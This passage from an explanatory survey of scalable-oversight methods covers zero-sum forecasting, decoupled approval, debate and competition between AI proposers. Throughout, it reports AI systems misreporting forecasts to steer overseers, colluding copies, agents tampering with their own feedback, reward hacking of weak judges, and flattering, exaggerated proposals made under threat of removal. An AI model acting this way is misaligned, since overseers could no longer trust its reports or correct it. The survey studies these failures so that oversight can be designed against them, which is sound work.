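The method can also handle a long list of actions. The overseer can split the list in half, ask forecasters to predict the result if the final choice comes from one half or the other, and repeat with the half that has the better forecast. Finding the best of 10^20 plans this way takes about 67 comparisons, provided the forecasters know how all the plans would turn out.

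The main weakness is that Hudson's proofs assume every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose the overseer averages the two forecasts, and forecaster 2 honestly gives A a 50% chance of success and B 60%. Forecaster 1 agrees about B but has learned that A will certainly fail. If it reports both beliefs honestly, the overseer takes B and both forecasters score zero. If it instead reports 11% for A and 0% for B, the averages are 30.5% for A and 30% for B. The overseer then takes A, which fails, and forecaster 1 beats forecaster 2 by about 0.24.

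Believing the more favourable forecast prevents this manipulation but can lead the overseer to ignore a correct warning. If forecaster 1 knows that B will fail and forecaster 2 gives B a 60% chance of success, the overseer believes forecaster 2 and takes B.

Hudson is less worried about unequal knowledge when both forecasts come from the same model. But the proofs also assume that forecasters care only about their scores. If two copies of a model both prefer A, they could both report B at 5%, each score zero, and get A.

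Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on ordinary accuracy learned to steer the simulated overseer towards predictable actions. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, and the overseer's results stopped improving. Models trained on the zero-sum score became more accurate on both measures, and the overseer's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. It worked best when Hudson randomly switched off parts of the model to produce two slightly different forecasts. This suggests that the method can still work when forecasts differ slightly, but the simulation is far simpler than any real decision.

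### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Forecasting methods have to wait for an outcome, but an overseer can judge an action that nobody carries out. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses such judgments to train agents. The method is meant to stop agents from interfering with their own feedback, for example by pressing a button that raises every rating.

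In ordinary training, the agent takes an action and then receives a rating for it. If the action was to press the button, the rating arrives inflated, so the agent learns to press it again. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the overseer to rate the other, k. Training then makes k more or less likely according to the rating.

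Suppose working deserves a rating of 1, pressing the button deserves 0, and pressing it adds 10 to the next rating. An ordinary agent receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button. A decoupled agent that chooses each action half the time gets an average bonus of 5 whichever action it asks about. Working then earns 6 on average and pressing the button earns 5, so the difference between them is still 1, which is correct.

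Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds when tampering adds the same amount to every rating. They acknowledge that this assumption is often too strong. For instance, an agent might persuade the overseer to approve of the action it has just taken, which would raise the rating for that action alone.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could corrupt their feedback by moving certain blocks. An agent trained in the ordinary way tampered in 78% of episodes. Agents trained with decoupled approval did so in 6% or 12%, depending on the learning algorithm, compared with 6% for an agent whose feedback was secure. Much of the improvement came from using approval to judge one step at a time, since the same two algorithms tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes without decoupling.

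The ratings in these tests came from a network that had already learned the task with secure rewards. Decoupling protects a human overseer's opinion from tampering, but the overseer would still have to imagine what the unexecuted action would have led to. Uesato and colleagues expect this to be harder than rating an action whose effects are visible.

MONA, a later method by Farquhar and colleagues, also uses the overseer's approval of single steps, but the overseer rates the action the agent takes instead of a separate one.

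### When even one bad trial is unacceptable

The overseer can't safely choose at random among all actions if one of them could destroy the firm's only copy of its data. If that action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn each time, an overseer who makes 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of taking it at least once. The overseer could remove dangerous actions from the draw, but only if they can recognise those actions without the adviser's help. Otherwise the adviser can get a good action removed by calling it dangerous, which is the same lie as reporting B at 5%.

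Decoupled approval doesn't prevent such accidents either, because the agent carries out an action that the overseer hasn't rated. Uesato and colleagues describe an alternative in which the overseer rates each proposed action before the agent takes it and can block it if the rating is too low. This is safer, but the overseer has to be available at every step.

An overseer can still reward an adviser for results or score two forecasters against each other in a zero-sum contest, since neither method requires trying an action that looks bad. Rewarding results is easier because it needs only one adviser and doesn't depend on two forecasters knowing the same things. But an overseer who wants to reject any action with more than a 1% chance of data loss needs an honest estimate of that chance, and only the zero-sum method rewards honest estimates.

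Even then, the reward for honesty about rare disasters can be tiny. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who calls a one-in-1,000 disaster impossible scores only 0.000001 worse on average than an honest one. The logarithmic score gives that claim an infinite penalty, but only if the disaster happens. A model that learns from its past scores may never have received that penalty, so the overseer would still need simulations or other evidence about the danger before approving the action.

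## Debates in which each side proposes a plan

Hudson's two forecasters compete to describe a list of actions that both already have. Two agents can also compete over the actions themselves. One agent proposes an action, and the second gains if it can name an alternative, called a rival plan, that the overseer prefers. In a debate, the agents also argue for their proposals before the overseer, who acts as the judge, and exactly one agent wins.

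When each side proposes a plan, an agent that leaves out plan B risks losing to an opponent that names it, so the overseer can learn about plan B without having to think of it.

### From counterproposals to debate

Christiano came to this idea because he found it hard to rate actions one at a time. In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, he explains that his rating of an action would depend on what else the system could have done. One remedy he describes is a critic who reviews each action and can propose an alternative. The overseer then adjusts the action's rating according to how good the alternative is. Plan A might get a high rating by itself but a much lower one after the critic proposes plan B.

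Christiano prefers a simpler version in which the overseer only says which of two actions is better. The same learning system can produce both actions and learn from the comparison, and neither side has to move second.

An overseer may approve an action only because they misunderstand it. As a remedy, Arbital's *In defense of maximization* suggests that the overseer could moderate an argument between two agents with alternative proposals. Other AI systems of similar ability could help the overseer notice misunderstandings and find the strongest objections.

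Irving and colleagues, with Christiano among them, turned argument between AI systems into a precise game:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the answers and statements and decides which agent wins.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each agent tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

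Developers could tell the judge to choose the agent that said the most useful true thing. Nobody assigns the agents a side. Developers would train the agents by having a model play against itself, as they do for Go. Irving and colleagues base their hopes for the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

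### The holiday debate

In the holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge can compare the two places, and Bob would win if the debate ended at this point because Bali sounds warmer.

Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali. The judge hadn't thought of this, and Alaska now looks better. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which makes Bali the better choice again. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

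The judge's confidence is a poor guide to when the debate should end. A judge who had forgotten about passports might have been certain that Bali was right after Bob's answer, and one who didn't know about the expedited service might have been just as certain about Alaska after Alice's objection.

Alice could also have responded to Bali by changing her answer to Hawaii, which is warm and requires no passport for Americans. She would lose under the rules, even if Hawaii were the best destination, because Bali was enough to show that Alaska wasn't. Friends planning a holiday would welcome the new suggestion, but in training the loss gives Alice a reason to start with Hawaii next time.

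Holding debaters to their first answer also makes lying harder. Irving and colleagues tested this in a simulation with images of handwritten digits. Two players, one assigned to be honest and the other to lie, saw the whole image and took turns revealing six pixels to a judge. The judge was a program that recognised the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game.

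### Why one rival can stand in for every unseen option

Suppose the judge can correctly rank any two options and gives ties to Alice. Alice names option a, and Bob wins if he can name an option b with v(b) > v(a). If Alice's option isn't the best in S, such a b exists, and a strong opponent will name one. Alice can therefore be sure of winning only if she names the best option, whereas without Bob she would need only an action that the judge approves.

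The judge compares only two plans, even if 10^20 are possible. The judge doesn't need to see the rest because Bob would have proposed one of them if it could beat Alice's. Bob only has to find a plan better than Alice's, not the best one, but the result is only as reliable as his search.

The judge's rankings must also be consistent. If the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Alaska to Hawaii and Hawaii to Bali, Bob can win no matter which of the three Alice proposes.

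Irving and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the arguments. A debate covers only one of the possible lines of argument. But if both debaters are strong, each will choose the line most likely to win, so the result is also evidence about the arguments they didn't make. Similarly, even an amateur can see who wins a Go game between professionals.

### One debate per action

An agent that works in steps can often choose its next action only after seeing the result of the last one. Irving and colleagues propose "one debate per action" for such agents. A task with 20 steps would need 20 debates, and people would not have time to judge them all. The researchers therefore suggest training another model to predict the judge's decisions and letting it judge most of the debates.

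The debates take place during training. Afterwards, the agent can state its action and carry it out without a debate. An overseer who approves that action still sees a single proposal, but the agent learned to choose actions while competing against a rival that could beat poor proposals. The overseer could also hold a debate before an irreversible action. Irving and colleagues note that debating agents need more computation than agents trained to answer directly, which could make the method less competitive.

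Debating one step at a time is awkward when the steps depend on one another, as in the firm's move to cheaper storage, because Alice has to defend the later steps to defend the first. The agents could debate the whole plan instead, but it might be too long for the judge to read. For long answers, Irving and colleagues propose that the debaters fix the full text at the start and show the judge only the parts they disagree about. If Bob's text is harmful, Alice can warn the judge before the judge has seen most of it.

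### Plans A and B before a judge

Suppose Alice proposes plan A, which is to switch off the firm's idle servers, and Bob answers with plan B, which is to move the firm to a cheaper supplier. The judge prefers plan B because it saves $100,000 a year, while plan A saves $50,000.

However, Alice points out that the firm's current supplier charges $80,000 for ending the contract early, so plan B would save only $20,000 in its first year. Plan A now looks better. Bob then quotes a clause that waives the fee if the firm gives three months' notice. Waiting three months costs a quarter of the first year's saving, which leaves $75,000. Bob wins if Alice has no answer to this.

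The judge only has to check one clause and do some arithmetic to reach this decision, not read the whole contract or search for other plans. But the judge must be able to confirm that the clause is real. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin toss, where two agents can't usefully debate whether it came up heads if the judge never sees the coin.

If the clause didn't exist, Alice would win with plan A, but plan A might still not be the best option. The firm might also have had plan E, which saves $90,000 and involves no fee, and Bob would then have done better to name it. So Bob has a reason to choose a rival plan that will survive Alice's objections over one that only looks impressive at first. Alice has a reason to start with plan B or plan E if she expects Bob to find it.

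The agent with the better plan doesn't always win the debate. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could punish a misleading statement even if this leaves the original question unanswered. If Bob had falsely claimed that the contract had no exit fee, the judge might have given Alice the win to discourage lying, even though plan B would still have been worth more than plan A. An overseer who uses a debate to make a real decision may therefore have to decide separately which agent to reward and which plan to approve.

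### What a critique alone would miss

Bob could instead act only as a critic, pointing out flaws in plan A without proposing a plan of his own. If plan A is legal, affordable and sure to save $50,000, an honest critic has nothing to object to. The overseer approves it and never learns that the firm could have saved twice as much. A critique can show that a plan is unacceptable, but to show that a better one was available, the critic has to say what it is. In the holiday debate, Bob objects to Alaska only by proposing Bali.

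A rival plan can also fail to protect the overseer. If plan A would expose customer records and the rival would delete them, the judge can choose the less harmful plan even though neither is acceptable. To prevent this, the overseer can let Bob propose doing nothing. Any plan that would leave the firm worse off then loses to doing nothing, if Bob can explain the harm. A critique can also complement a rival plan, as it did when Alice raised the exit fee.

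A critic may need to find only one mistake, which is easier than coming up with a workable rival plan and defending it. When each side proposes a plan, the judge also has to compare two plans instead of checking a claim about one, and pairwise judging has its own biases.

### Plans that are hard to compare

Suppose plan B would make the firm's website slower. A judge may not know how to weigh $50,000 against a slower site. Irving and colleagues consider this problem for the choice between Alaska and Bali, and would let Alice argue that the two are too different to compare. The judge should reward her for saying so only if her argument holds up. Bob can respond by showing that his option has an advantage that nothing about the other option offsets. For example, he might show that plan B slows down only reports that run overnight, when nobody is waiting for them.

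If judges accept this defence too easily, Alice can use it every time and the debate becomes useless. Developers would notice that, though they might miss the opposite problem, where Alice should admit that she can't compare the plans but Bob can't win by pointing that out.

An overseer who can't compare two plans can still approve either one as acceptable if both clear the bar.

Some comparisons are easier because the judge can add up the parts. Bob might say that plan B saves $60,000 on servers, $25,000 on storage and $15,000 on licences, and Alice can challenge any figure she thinks is wrong. Irving and colleagues expect this to work when the judge can combine the considerations with a simple operation such as addition. They are less sure about evidence that people combine in more complicated ways.

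Chance makes it even harder to debate a plan's consequences. Alice could describe ten events that together would make plan B fail. If each has an even chance of following the one before, no single step sounds far-fetched, but the chance of the whole sequence is about one in 1,000. Bob could describe an equally plausible sequence in which plan B succeeds, to show that such stories can't settle the question. A dishonest debater could use the same tactic to cast doubt on a fair forecast. Irving and colleagues didn't find a general solution.

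### Attractive rivals with hidden flaws

Alice can reveal the exit fee only if she knows about it. If Bob is much more capable than she is, he can propose plans with flaws she won't find. Irving and colleagues would therefore use the same model for both sides. They also suggest giving each agent access to the other's internal calculations, which would make deliberate lies easy to detect, though not necessarily easy to refute. But two copies of the same model may overlook the same flaw, and then neither can tell the judge about it.

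Even if Alice knows about a flaw, she may struggle to explain it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice names the first step she thinks is wrong, and the debate narrows until the judge has to check only a single inference, perhaps one containing terms the judge has never seen. They expect this to make readers uneasy, and they say experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge this way.

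Judges may also refuse to believe a true objection because it conflicts with what they already think. Irving and colleagues suggest combining the votes of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and identifying questions that people can't judge reliably. They also suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the judge is still changing sides at the end, the debate hasn't worked, and an overseer could reject both plans.

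The rules can encourage Bob to gamble. Suppose he has found nothing better than plan A. He is allowed to name plan A too and try to give the more useful explanation, so he doesn't have to lie. But if he expects to lose that way, proposing an exciting plan with a well-hidden flaw gives him another chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give Alice a score from −1 to 1 and Bob the negative of that score. A gamble that usually ends in a heavy defeat would then leave him worse off on average than a narrow loss.

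The judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject an excellent plan because it looks bad. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) gives the example of perfect endgame play, which can seem bizarre to people. An honest adviser who needs to win a weaker player's trust may have to recommend moves that both are strong and look strong. Similarly, Alice may avoid the best plan if she doesn't think she can defend it to this judge.

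### Experiments with fixed answers

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers and show the judge all the options from the start. They test whether arguments help a judge choose between given options, but not whether a rival can find an option that the judge has overlooked.

In the main experiments of their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to argue for. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models, three of them weaker, acted as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges also did better with debate than by themselves, but mainly when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped only a little or not at all. Cutting the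 debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

Kenton and colleagues also examined debates in which one side argued for its own choice of answer and the other had to defend the remaining one. When a single adviser chose its own answer, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected a few more correct ones. This result is encouraging for an overseer who has to catch bad proposals.

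In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on people. They collected 507 judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued positions the researchers had assigned, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, only modestly better than chance, while a single adviser produced no improvement. The initial accuracy was below 50% partly because the researchers made sure that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

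The results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also tested combining several judges. Weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining judges significantly helped the AI judges.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, came closer to a contest between independent proposals. They asked two models the same difficult exam questions and kept 620 on which the models disagreed and exactly one was right. Each model had therefore chosen its own position, but couldn't change it during the debates. The judges were two much weaker models, which answered 19.6% of the questions correctly without help.

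The judges were right 49.2% of the time with a debate, and 57.0% when they read separate arguments from the two models, which never saw each other's work. When the models discussed their disagreement and could adopt each other's answers, the judges were right 62.1% of the time. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have done better than all three methods, at 64.6%, but an overseer might not know which model to trust.

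In the cooperative discussions, the models agreed at least 96% of the time, and the judge almost always accepted what they agreed on, so it did little to catch shared mistakes. Jiang and colleagues assume the models are trying to find the truth, and they warn that both methods are vulnerable to models that aren't. Two agents that both prefer plan A could just agree on it. Cooperation also lost its advantage with stronger judges, which did slightly better with debates.

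### Experiments with critics

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes tests in which one model wrote a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and another, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. Both models chose their own positions, but the critic could not propose a competing solution. The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The critic helped in three, where judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when the model that wrote the solution argued alone.

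In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. For tasks like these, one independent critique may give an overseer most of the benefit of a debate with less work.

Except for the digit game, whose simulated players searched for good moves, the experiments described so far used models that researchers had not trained through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play two assigned roles, an author of mathematical solutions and a critic. The critic's reward rose whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. The judge was a weaker model that didn't change during training.

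Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near the peak for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

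In early trials, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer objections, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated objections. An agent that attacks plans could learn to do the same, and the overseer would then reject good plans along with bad ones.

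### Experiments with proposals and actions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used 145 questions without a correct answer in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Many were moral dilemmas with two possible actions. In one format, the first debater chose which side to defend and its opponent took the other. Before choosing, the first debater read a description of a judge whose values conflicted with views the debater had expressed earlier. The models tended to choose the side the judge would like. They were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured earlier, but another AI model rated their arguments for the opposite side as better written. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second.

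A debater that can choose its proposal may therefore pick what the judge already likes. In plans A and B, for example, it could name the supplier the overseer used in a previous job. The experiment can't show whether the judges made good decisions, because the dilemmas had no agreed answers and nobody carried out the actions.

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had groups of models write competing proposals. In one task, four leading models of mid-2025 developed research proposals for open-ended questions. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models that only one proposal could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. A language model rated the texts for exaggeration, aggression, alarmist language and flattery. The combined score rose from 0.25 in an ordinary group discussion to 1.15 in the competition, while a measure of factual accuracy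 fell from 0.28 to 0.10.

Adding a judge who gave fair, task-focused comments after every round lowered the score for competitive behaviour to 0.55 and raised factual accuracy to 0.21. On a separate task with factual answers, competition reduced the share of correct responses from 24% to 20%, and adding the fair judge reduced it to 10%. The instructions combined competition with a threat of removal, so the experiment can't show how much harm comes from competition alone. The results suggest that asking agents for rival plans can give the overseer more exaggerated claims to check.

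Most tests with an agent's own actions have not included agents arguing for competing actions. *No Action Without a NOD* (2026) describes a method called debate, which samples three possible next actions for a customer-service agent and has an AI judge choose the safest and most accurate one that follows company policy. The judge sees all three actions, but no agent argues for any of them, so the method is closer to choosing from a list than to a debate.

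*AgentSpec* (2026) includes a discussion among three agents about how to deliver an order. One wanted to leave it at the door, and the other two wanted to hand it to the customer. After reading the arguments, one agent suggested knocking, which was faster than finding the customer and gave better service than leaving the order outside. The others eventually agreed. Under the rules of the holiday debate, an agent that switched to a new option would lose, just as Alice would if she switched to Hawaii. Cooperation can therefore produce a plan that neither side of a strict debate is allowed to introduce after the start. However, this single conversation doesn't show how often such discussions lead to better actions.

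*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) gives an example in which two agents proposed different chess moves, read each other's suggestions and settled on a third. Each agent chose which move to propose, but no judge decided between them and neither gained by defeating the other.

None of these tests combines rival plans, a contest before a weaker judge and a measurement of how good each plan was. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* proposes something close to this. Two advisers would each choose a move to recommend and debate their choices before a weaker player. Researchers would assign one adviser to help the player win and the other to make the player lose, without telling the player which was which. Strong chess programs can evaluate every legal move, so researchers could estimate how much better the player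 could have done.

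## What competition between proposers guarantees

An overseer with two agents may not need to trust either of them. If each agent wants its own plan approved, each has to consider what the other could offer, which limits how bad the winning plan can be. How much this helps depends on how evenly matched the agents are, what they know about each other, and whether they care about winning or only about which action the overseer takes.

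### The second-best proposer

*Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) extends the delegated-choice model to several agents. Each agent has its own options and proposes one of them. The overseer learns v for every proposal and approves the best, using a fixed rule to break ties. An agent receives u(a) if the overseer approves its proposal a, and nothing if a rival wins. One of its examples is a funding agency that chooses among proposals from researchers, each of whom could have proposed several projects.

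Suppose two agents know each other's options. The first agent can propose plan A, which saves the firm $50,000, or plan B, which saves $100,000, and it prefers plan A. If the second agent has a plan E that saves $90,000, plan A would lose, so the first agent proposes plan B and wins. But if the second agent's best plan saved only $40,000, the first agent could win with plan A, and the firm would never hear about plan B.

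In a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the overseer gets a proposal at least as good as the second-best proposer's best option. Proposers are ranked by how good their best option is for the overseer. If the winning proposal were worse than the second-best proposer's best option, a losing agent could gain by proposing its own best option and winning.

Unlike a bar for a single agent, this rule doesn't require the overseer to know the distribution of options. Because competition replaces the bar, the overseer also doesn't have to reject a proposal that is better than nothing. The agents have no reason to doubt that the overseer will follow the rule, since the overseer would want to approve the better of two proposals anyway.

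The fixed rule for ties matters. If the overseer tossed a coin between equally good proposals, two agents might both offer a poor plan they like, since each would still win half the time.

### Two agents with ten options each

Suppose each of two agents has 10 options with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average value of the best of all 20 is 20/21, or about 0.95. Each agent's own best option averages 10/11, and the lower of these two bests averages

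2 × 10/11 − 20/21 ≈ 0.87.

The overseer therefore gets at least 0.87 on average, whatever the agents prefer.

The actual result is higher, because the stronger agent rarely has an option that only just beats its rival's best. The table compares this contest with a single agent that has all 20 options. A hostile agent proposes the worst option the overseer would approve, and an indifferent agent's preferences are unrelated to v.

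| Arrangement | Average value, hostile agents | Average value, indifferent agents |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no bar | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| One agent, with the best bar for that type of agent | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Two rivals that know each other's options, no bar | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| The overseer sees all 20 options | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The uniform distribution is favourable because both agents nearly always have something good. Suppose instead that each agent has an excellent option half the time and otherwise only worthless ones. Half the time, exactly one agent has an excellent option. That agent faces no competition, so it can propose a worthless option that it likes better. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for two agents that draw their options from the same distribution. The overseer's average loss can be as high as half of the largest possible value, and with many agents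 it can still be as high as 37% of that value.

In such cases, an overseer who knows that excellent options exist can set a bar that rules out anything worse, and the lone agent then has to propose its excellent option. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also prove that dividing one agent's options among several agents with the same preferences never hurts an overseer who sets the right bar.

More rivals raise the guarantee but take more time to review. With five agents and 10 options each, the second-best proposer's best option averages 0.96. If the overseer has time to read only three proposals, chosen at random, the guarantee falls to the best option of the fourth-best proposer, which averages 0.88. An agent with a poor proposal can then win if the overseer happens not to read the better ones.

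### When one proposer is far stronger

The guarantee is weak if one agent has a much better plan than the rest. Suppose the strongest agent has a plan that saves $1 million but prefers plan A, which saves $50,000, and no other agent can save more than $40,000. The strongest agent proposes plan A and wins, leaving the firm with a regret of $950,000. Hajiaghayi and colleagues use a case like this to show that an overseer who doesn't know the distribution can lose almost all of the best option's value.

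With several agents, a bar can still guarantee half of the best value on average, as with a single agent. No rule can guarantee more in general, because the weaker agents may add nothing.

This case matters for AI oversight because developers may want to pair a capable agent they don't trust with a weaker model they do. The weaker model is then the second-best proposer, so competition guarantees only a plan as good as the best one that model can find. If the weaker model is honest, the overseer could get that plan by asking it directly. The stronger agent has to match that plan to win, but it doesn't have to offer the best one it can find.

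### When proposers cannot see each other's options

The guarantee can also fail for evenly matched agents if they know only the distribution of each other's options. An agent then has to weigh how much it likes an option against the chance that the option will win.

Suppose an agent expects its rival to propose the worst of 10 options whose values to the overseer are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The agent would win 65% of the time with an option worth 0.1 to the overseer, and 99.9% of the time with one worth 0.5. If the agent gains 2.36 from winning with the first and 1.00 from winning with the second, it proposes the first, which is worse for the overseer, because its expected gain is 1.54 rather than 1.00.

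Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct preferences for which this reasoning holds at every value. Each agent then does best by proposing the option that is worst for the overseer, as long as the others do the same. With two agents and 10 options each, all with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the overseer gets 0.13 on average, while the best of the 20 options is worth 0.95 on average. With 100 options each, the overseer's average falls to about 0.01.

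This doesn't happen when the agents know each other's options, because an agent that knows its favourite will lose gives up nothing by offering a better option. Hajiaghayi and colleagues compare the effect to a sealed-bid auction, in which bidders who can't see the other bids offer less than the item is worth to them.

The example requires preferences strongly opposed to the overseer's. If u and v are unrelated and both uniform, it is an approximate equilibrium for every agent to propose whichever of its options is best for the overseer, meaning that there is a limit on how much any agent could gain by doing something else. The limit established in the proof is high, at 0.39 with many agents and 0.86 with two, on a scale where the largest possible gain is 1. The result therefore gives little reason to expect two agents to behave this way.

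An overseer who knows the distribution can again use a bar. In the example with 20 options, the bar that works best against a hostile agent guarantees at least 0.86 on average, even if both agents propose the worst option that passes.

The overseer could also let whichever agent is behind replace its proposal with a better one, and end the contest when that agent has nothing better to offer. The winning plan is then at least as good as the loser's best option, even if neither agent knew the other's options at the start. This takes more of the overseer's time, and it works only if the losing agent keeps trying. The debate rules that Irving and colleagues proposed don't allow agents to replace their proposals.

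Agents that meet repeatedly might also learn to take turns winning with poor plans. Hajiaghayi and colleagues leave repeated contests to later research.

### Agents that care about the action, not about winning

In the model above, an agent gains nothing when a rival's plan wins, even if it likes that plan. An AI agent might instead care about which action the overseer takes, regardless of who suggested it. Two agents that both prefer plan A would then be satisfied if either got it approved, and neither would have a reason to mention plan B.

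*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies competition between agents of this kind. Several AI models advise a user, who then chooses an action. Each developer commits in advance to how its model will respond. In one version, the user tests all the models and works only with the one that gives the best results on average. Every developer gains or loses from the user's action, including those whose models weren't chosen.

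The main condition is that the user's interests are close to a weighted combination of the models' interests. Let u_i(a) be the value of action a to model i. There must be weights w_i that are zero or positive and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

| w₁u₁(a) + … + w_k u_k(a) + c − v(a) | ≤ ε

for every action and every possible state of the world. The number ε measures how far the combination is from the user's own values.

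Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug 1 is worth 0.4 to a patient and drug 2 is worth 0.6. Each model's utility is the prescribed drug's worth to the patient, plus 0.3 if the drug is its sponsor's. The first model's utilities are therefore 0.7 for drug 1 and 0.6 for drug 2, and the second model's are 0.4 and 0.9. The averages are 0.55 and 0.75, and subtracting 0.15 from each gives exactly the patient's values of 0.4 and 0.6. The condition holds with ε = 0, even though the first model would choose the worse drug for the patient.

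If the doctor were about to prescribe drug 1, the second model could gain by showing that drug 2 is better, and the doctor would take that advice. The first model could not then persuade the doctor to switch back, because it would have no better advice to offer.

The proof generalises this reasoning. Suppose the user gets v in equilibrium but could have got v* from a perfectly aligned model. Any of the models could switch to behaving like the aligned one, and the user would then choose it. In equilibrium, none of them wants to switch, so each is at least as satisfied with the current outcome as with the aligned one. The weighted average of their interests must then also be at least as high for the current outcome. Since that average is within ε of the user's own value, apart from the constant,

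v* − c − ε ≤ v − c + ε, and so v ≥ v* − 2ε.

The user doesn't need to know the weights. They only have to exist.

However, the user must be able to tell which model gives the best results, which is hard if they never see what the rejected actions would have led to. Collina and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that the developers reach an equilibrium of a very complicated game and that the user draws the right conclusions from all of the models' output. They also assume that developers fix their models' behaviour in advance, which they expect to become less realistic as agents retain more information and change over time.

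In small simulations with three to nine actions and up to six models, the user's equilibrium result was never below the guaranteed minimum and was usually well above it. Adding a second model usually made a large difference. The simulations calculated the user's choices exactly, so they don't show how well a person would do.

### Copies with a shared bias

Copies of one model don't provide this kind of competition, because they have identical preferences. If they all prefer plan A to plan B, every weighted average of their interests also ranks plan A above plan B, however many copies there are. No copy would gain from telling the firm about plan B, so plan A is stable.

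Different companies' models can share a bias too. Suppose the patient would do best with exercise and no drugs, but every drug company profits more when doctors prescribe some drug. The models might compete honestly over which drug is best and still all steer the doctor away from exercise.

Collina and colleagues describe another way the condition could arise. Perhaps every developer tries to match the user's values and misses in a different direction. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the average of enough models will be close to the user's values. For a failure probability of δ, the number of models has to exceed

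ln(2 × number of actions × number of states / δ) / (2ε²).

With 10 actions, 10 states, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to 415 models. The total grows slowly with the number of actions, and about 2,600 models would be enough for 10^20 plans.

Independence is the weak point of this calculation. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

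σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k),

where σ² is the variance of one model's error and k is the number of models. With 415 independent models, the typical error of the average is about 5% of a single model's. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 71%, and adding more models hardly reduces it.

Experiments by Collina and colleagues give some indirect evidence about shared errors. They simulated 100 advisers by asking GPT-4.1 to reword a prompt in 100 ways, then compared the advisers' film ratings with average human ratings. The simple average of the advisers' ratings was further from the human ratings than the best single adviser's ratings were. If the advisers' errors had been independent and centred on zero, averaging 100 advisers should have removed most of the error. This suggests that the advisers shared a bias, which is unsurprising because they were all the same model with reworded instructions.

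The best weighted combination reduced the squared error by about 71% for films and 52% for a set of 1,000 ethical scenarios, compared with the best single adviser. In the ethics test, though, the "human" was also a language model following the original prompt. A further test compared nine language models' answers to opinion surveys with real people's answers. A weighted combination of the models again came closer to people's opinions than any single model did.

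These results support the idea that a combination can match people better than any of its parts, but they measure the average error over many questions. The theory requires a small error for each of the actions that the models might steer the user towards. A combination could match the user on nearly every plan and still be wrong about the one plan that all the models would steer the user towards.

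### Information that only one proposer has

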